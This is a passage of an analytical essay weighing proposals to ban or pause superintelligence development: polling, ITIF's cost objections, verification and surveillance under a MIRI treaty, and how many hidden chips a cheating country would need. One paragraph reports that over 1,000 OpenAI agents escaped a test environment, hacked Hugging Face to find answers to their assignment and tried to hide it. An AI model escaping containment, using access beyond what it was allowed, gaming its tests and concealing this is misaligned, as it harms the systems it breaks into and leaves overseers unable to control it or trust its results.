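Other polls ask about speed or oversight. In an AP-NORC survey published in October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. The Institute's figure is the same only by coincidence, because its question was different. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want only a slower pace or better rules. Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) describes another of its polls, in which more than eight in ten of 1,004 likely voters favoured human oversight and rejected careless development. The pollsters had people choose between opposing statements, which tends to produce large majorities because hardly anyone favours carelessness.

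These numbers also do not show how many people would still want a ban if it meant waiting longer for a cancer treatment or if China refused to join, which are the problems opponents stress.

### What a ban would cost

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, thinks a ban would be a serious mistake. In ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), he argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower the cost of living, and that many of the worst dangers are speculative. He would rather see safety research and testing continue alongside development. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) adds that governments should monitor incidents and audit high-risk systems instead of outlawing the advancement of knowledge.

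Castro is right that nobody has observed a superintelligence doing harm, but the gains that only superintelligence could bring are equally speculative. The benefits he calls already tangible come from existing AI, which MIRI's treaty would let people keep using. His objection is stronger against the Sanders-Casar proposal, whose wide definition might cover some existing models, and against the pause that would come with it. MIRI's researchers also concede that their plan gives up some useful AI.

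Experts disagree about how large the danger is. In a 2023 survey that MIRI's researchers cite, 38 per cent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most put the chance lower. MIRI's researchers think even 10 per cent would be unacceptable, as it would be for a nuclear reactor. But a reactor's designers can estimate the odds of an accident from tests and failure records, and nobody has such records for superintelligence.

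Some of the evidence has changed since Castro wrote in 2025 that AI systems were tools and not autonomous threats. In July 2026 the public learned that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and worked together to break the company's restrictions. Axios reports that they hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment and tried to hide what they were doing. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Cheating on a test is far less serious than overthrowing a government, but the incident undermines the idea that developers can reliably contain the systems they already have.

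The military argument against stopping depends on whether others stop too. Miotti quotes the head of America's National Security Agency as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A country that stopped developing such models while its rivals continued would have to defend itself with older tools than its attackers had, but it wouldn't have this disadvantage if everyone stopped.

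Castro assumes that China won't stop just because the United States does, and MIRI's researchers largely agree. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. That is a serious problem for Sanders and Casar, whose ban would apply whatever China did. It is less of a problem for Aguirre, who would have the United States pause first and tell other countries that it might resume if they didn't follow, or for MIRI, whose treaty would include both countries from the start.

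### Who would do the watching

Verifying a ban could also require a lot of surveillance. Aguirre thinks it needn't, because the rules would directly affect only a few chip companies and the owners of large clusters. A regulator could count a chip's operations without seeing the data or the model. This is a good answer as long as dangerous training requires thousands of specialised chips. If better algorithms made such training possible on home computers, inspectors would have to monitor those too, which MIRI's researchers doubt would be possible and think would be wrong.

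The paper's draft would instead have American and Chinese officials monitor researchers. Officials could interview people who used to work on forbidden topics, track where they were employed and place auditors inside some organisations. The paper estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. That is a small number to monitor, but the wider research field includes tens of thousands of people, and some of the most worrying projects might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

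The public in either country would find it hard to accept a Chinese official questioning an American scientist about her research, even with an American official in the room. The treaty would also give two governments control over who may own large numbers of AI chips. Other countries could join the Executive Council only if both governments agreed, and amendments would need only the Council's consent.

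MIRI's researchers admit that governments could abuse some of these powers, but they argue that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed orders, between one and ten people might end up controlling it. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and controllable. But someone who thinks it is decades away would see the treaty as concentrating power now to prevent a hypothetical concentration later.

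### Could a country cheat?

Supporters of a ban rely heavily on the fact that few organisations can reach the frontier. Miotti points to the three companies that dominate chip design, chip-making and lithography, and to data centres that use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite pictures to follow the construction of one such data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

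How much a cheater could do depends on how many chips it can hide. The table uses MIRI's assumptions about chip speed and its judgements about detection.

| Hidden H100s | Chance of detection | Time to do 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to do 10²⁷ FLOP | Time to match today's 10²⁷ after three years of threefold gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Very low | 2 years | 2,000 years | 74 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years | 1.2 years |
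| 10,000 | Probably high | 28 hours | 3.2 years | 43 days |
| 100,000 | Very high | 3 hours | 117 days | 4 days |

With current methods, a country that hid 1,000 chips could break MIRI's limit in under two weeks but would need decades to reach Aguirre's. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence needs. If it needs about 10²⁷ FLOP, a country cheating on this scale would have no hope of building it at first, but after three years of normal progress in algorithms it would need little more than a year. Most of the supporters' case on cheating therefore depends on whether a ban on research would work, which inspectors would find hardest to check.

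Miotti compares the task to controlling nuclear weapons, and notes that nobody has used one in war since 1945. But several countries have built them since then, and MIRI's researchers think a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a full-scale nuclear war. They accept that their treaty might fail. They write that if it began to fail, leaders might have to weigh the risk that a secret project would succeed against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

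Miotti also concedes that within a few years the resources needed to build superintelligence could become too small to monitor, and that terrorists might eventually be able to assemble them. He sees this as a reason to act quickly, but a ban adopted in time would still have to stop the decline in required resources or cope with it.
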